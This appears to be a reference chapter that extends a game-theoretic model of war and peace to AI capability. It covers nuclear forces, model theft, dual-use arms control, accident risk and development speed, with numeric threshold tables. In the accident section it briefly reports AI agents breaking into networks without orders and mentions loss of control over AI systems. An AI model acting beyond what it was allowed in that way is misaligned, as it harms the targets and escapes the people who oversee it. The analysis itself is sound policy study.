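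In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) gives reasons to doubt that better tracking would be enough. An attacker would have to follow mobile launchers across a large country, send their positions to its own weapons, and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones are short of power and communicate poorly. Watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. James Fearon, in the collection from Perry World House, adds that nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys and vary its routines. Horowitz acknowledges that these objections weaken if AI, batteries and communications all improve faster than most experts expect.

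The threshold depends heavily on how much of the victim's strength survives a surprise attack. In the running example, half survives, and the threshold at a stock of 20 is 0.9. If better tracking let either side reduce the other to a quarter of its strength, the threshold would be 11.9. If only a fifth survived, it would be 13.1, and a peace worth 12 would fail.

An AI gap would probably give this ability to only one side. If only the leader could reduce its rival to a quarter, the threshold would be 8.8, because the rival would still have no reason to attack first. If the leader could disarm its rival completely, the threshold would be 11.5.

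Governments may react long before anyone can carry out such a strike. Pimpale expects states that fear one to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. A lagging state might also sabotage its rival's AI programme while the gap is still small. He thinks a treaty would be hard to reach because the leader would give up an advantage and get little in return.

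Horowitz's main argument is that the more confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in them in dangerous ways. A state that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate parts of its warning or launch systems.

Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest soon after armed forces adopt a new system, when people tend to trust it too much. In 1983, a Soviet warning computer reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be an error. An officer who trusted the computer too much might have reported an attack. After a new system has failed a few times, people may trust it too little, and their trust comes to match its performance only with experience. Horowitz says that AI is still too new in this field for anyone to test these predictions.

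If he is right, growing stocks of dangerous AI capability could endanger peace indirectly. They would weaken governments' confidence in their nuclear forces. Governments would then try to restore that confidence through automation, which would make accidents more likely.

### Copying and theft

A thief who copies an AI model adds to their own stock without reducing the owner's, whereas stealing a missile leaves its owner with one fewer. Miles Brundage, also writing for Perry World House, says the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their models. After a theft, computing power would be the main limit on what the thief could do.

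Theft makes the two states' stocks of AI capability more equal. As in the earlier examples of a weaker side catching up, this endangers peace if the stocks are moderate and protects it if they are large. But theft can also change the balance overnight, which building missiles could never do. A leading state that expects to lose its advantage this way has more reason to use it early.

Copying also protects the owner, because a state can keep copies of its models in many places. An attack on its data centres would then destroy computing power but not the models. If the state kept or could replace enough computers to run them, it could recover faster than a state that had lost its missiles. This makes a first strike less rewarding and lowers the threshold.

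### Technology with civilian uses

Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that the benefit of peace does not depend on how many weapons the two sides have. This is reasonable for warheads, which produce nothing in peacetime. It fits AI less well, because systems that can find flaws in a rival's software can also help a company fix its own.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses of a technology affect arms control. Almost all military technology has some civilian use, so the paper assesses 24 technologies on how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, an agreement needs more thorough inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is used widely, inspectors will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

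| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyberweapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

States could accept intrusive inspections of nuclear plants because the plants have few uses, so an inspector learns little about the rest of the economy. For the technologies in the last cell, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They isolated the effect of technology, so politics could still prevent an agreement in any of the other cells.

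In a later chapter for Perry World House, they place AI in the dead zone too. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or a watermark that others can verify. Companies might join to avoid losing access to profitable markets. But a state that wanted to hide military work could leave off the watermark, so the proposal still needs a way to find unmarked systems.

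In the weapons model, two states would therefore find it hard to agree to stay at the safe, low end of the curve. Each would also have to treat part of the other's civilian AI industry as a possible military stock.

### If peace pays more as AI improves

This reference adds the next two changes to the model as illustrations. The first makes the benefit of peace depend on the stock, so π becomes π(*k*). Growing stocks then make peace safer only where π(*k*) rises faster than the threshold.

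Suppose that in the running example peace is worth 12 per period with no AI, and each unit of capability adds 0.5.

| Stock *k* | Benefit of peace π(*k*) | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 15.5 | 16.8 | −1.3 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 21.1 |

Peace now fails only at stocks between about 5.7 and 9.1, instead of between 4.2 and 12.3. But between stocks of about 2.5 and 7.4, each additional unit still makes peace more fragile, because it raises the threshold by more than the 0.5 it adds to the benefit of peace. From 5 to 6, the threshold rises by 1.9. If each unit added about 0.7 or more to the benefit, peace would hold at every stock, although the benefit's margin over the threshold would still shrink at intermediate stocks.

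This assumes that war would end the civilian benefits. If the benefits were the same in war as in peace, they would add the same amount to every payoff. The threshold would then rise by exactly as much as π(*k*), so the benefits would not make peace any safer.

The benefits that give a government reason to avoid war are therefore those that depend on good relations, such as imported chips, foreign customers and data centres abroad. Software that helps a country's own hospitals would mostly keep working in a war, so it gives the government little reason to avoid one. Export controls weaken the stabilising effect because they leave each country with less to lose from a break with the other.

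### If AI systems can cause accidents

In the weapons model, arsenals do nothing until a government orders an attack. AI agents have already broken into networks without orders from any government, and private companies own most of the leading systems.

The second change adds accidents. Suppose each period of peace carries a chance *h* of an accident that costs each side *L* and ends the game. It could be a loss of control over an AI system, or an intrusion that the victim mistakes for an attack. Let *V* be the value of peace that lasts until an accident happens. This period brings π. Next period, the two sides either still have *V*, with a chance of 1 − *h*, or lose *L*. So

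*V* = π + δ[(1 − *h*)*V* − *hL*],

which gives

*V* = (π − δ*hL*)/(1 − δ(1 − *h*)).

With π at 12 and δ at 0.9, peace without accidents is worth 120. A 1% chance of an accident that does 200 in damage, as much as the worst war damage in the example, reduces this to 94. If the accident does 1,000 in damage, peace is worth 28.

Peace can last under strategic uncertainty if *V* is at least *F* + *W* − *S*. The table shows the smallest benefit of peace that is enough for peace to last, assuming each unit of capability adds 0.1% to the chance of an accident per period.

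| Stock *k* | Chance of accident *h* | Threshold without accidents | Threshold if *L* = 200 | Threshold if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 13.6 | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 16.8 | 19.1 | 24.2 |
| 10 | 1% | 15.5 | 18.7 | 25.9 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.9 | 4.7 | 19.1 |
| 30 | 3% | −6.5 | −2.9 | 18.7 |

If the loss from an accident is 200, the dangerous range for a peace worth 12 widens to stocks between about 3.5 and 14.6. If the loss is 1,000, that peace fails at every stock above about 1.9. The value peace must have to hold still falls once stocks are large, but never below about 18, so a peace worth 12 no longer becomes safe again at large stocks.

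The calculation so far assumes that war ends the danger of an accident, perhaps by destroying both sides' data centres. On that assumption, the worse the accident would be, the more reason each side has to attack. This resembles the argument that states will sabotage a rival's AI project partly because they fear the rival will lose control of it.

The result changes if accidents can also happen during a war. If the risk is the same as in peace and the payoffs of war also arrive period by period, the expected loss from accidents lowers both sides of the comparison equally and cancels out, much as the loss from catastrophe does in Tan's model. At a stock of 7, with *L* at 1,000, the threshold falls from 24.2 back to 16.8.

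War might make accidents more likely, because governments would rush systems into use and drop safeguards. If war doubled the chance of an accident from 0.7% to 1.4%, the threshold would fall to 10.3. A peace worth 12 would then survive at a stock where it would fail if accidents were impossible.

The effect of accident risk on peace therefore depends on whether governments expect a war to raise or lower that risk. A war would probably raise it if most computing power survived, and Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could destroy the other's AI infrastructure without using nuclear weapons. This is a reason to think accident risk could discourage war. But a government might believe that a small act of sabotage against one project would remove the danger without leading to war, in which case a greater risk would still be a reason to attack.

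### Whether faster development would be safer

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. She expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away and argues that moving faster, with enough openness, could shorten the dangerous period.

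In the running example, if both stocks grow by one unit per period, they take about eight periods to cross the range in which a peace worth 12 fails. If they grow by two, they take about four. In the strict model, war starts as soon as the stocks enter the range. If each period in the range instead carries a 5% chance of war, the slower crossing has a 34% chance of ending in war and the faster one 19%.

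Faster growth helps only if a second safe range follows the dangerous one. Nuclear weapons have that second range in the model, but AI may not. If a decisive advantage makes the prize for winning too large, or if accidents do enough damage and are more likely in peace than in war, faster growth ends the two states' safe early period sooner and leaves them in danger.

Faster growth could also make accidents more likely. Brundage reports that two years ago AI companies sometimes held models back for many months, whereas external testing now often takes days or weeks. He thinks better safety procedures explain some of the change and competition explains the rest. Doubling the speed of growth halves the length of the crossing, so the total risk of an accident during it rises if the chance of an accident per period more than doubles.

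A faster pace could also change the balance between the two states. At the current pace, a three-month lag means the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower's can. If capability doubled twice as fast, the same lag would let the leader's models handle tasks 2.7 times as long, and the follower would have more reason to fear the gap.

Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that there is enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress through published test results, the computing power used and similar signs. She acknowledges that a state hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy, and that a state that opens up alone could put itself at a disadvantage. A rushed, secret race could have all the ambiguity she fears and leave less time to clear up misunderstandings.

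Her other claim is that AGI could reduce misunderstanding by helping governments forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. In a global game, better private forecasts would not lower the threshold, since each side would still be unsure how the other read the situation. A forecast that both sides could see, and that each knew the other could see, would be more useful. If it removed all strategic uncertainty, the threshold at a stock of 7 would fall from 16.8 to 7.2. Kreps's proposal for shared simulation methods could help produce such forecasts, but only if the two governments trusted the same simulations. Racing gives them less time to build that trust.
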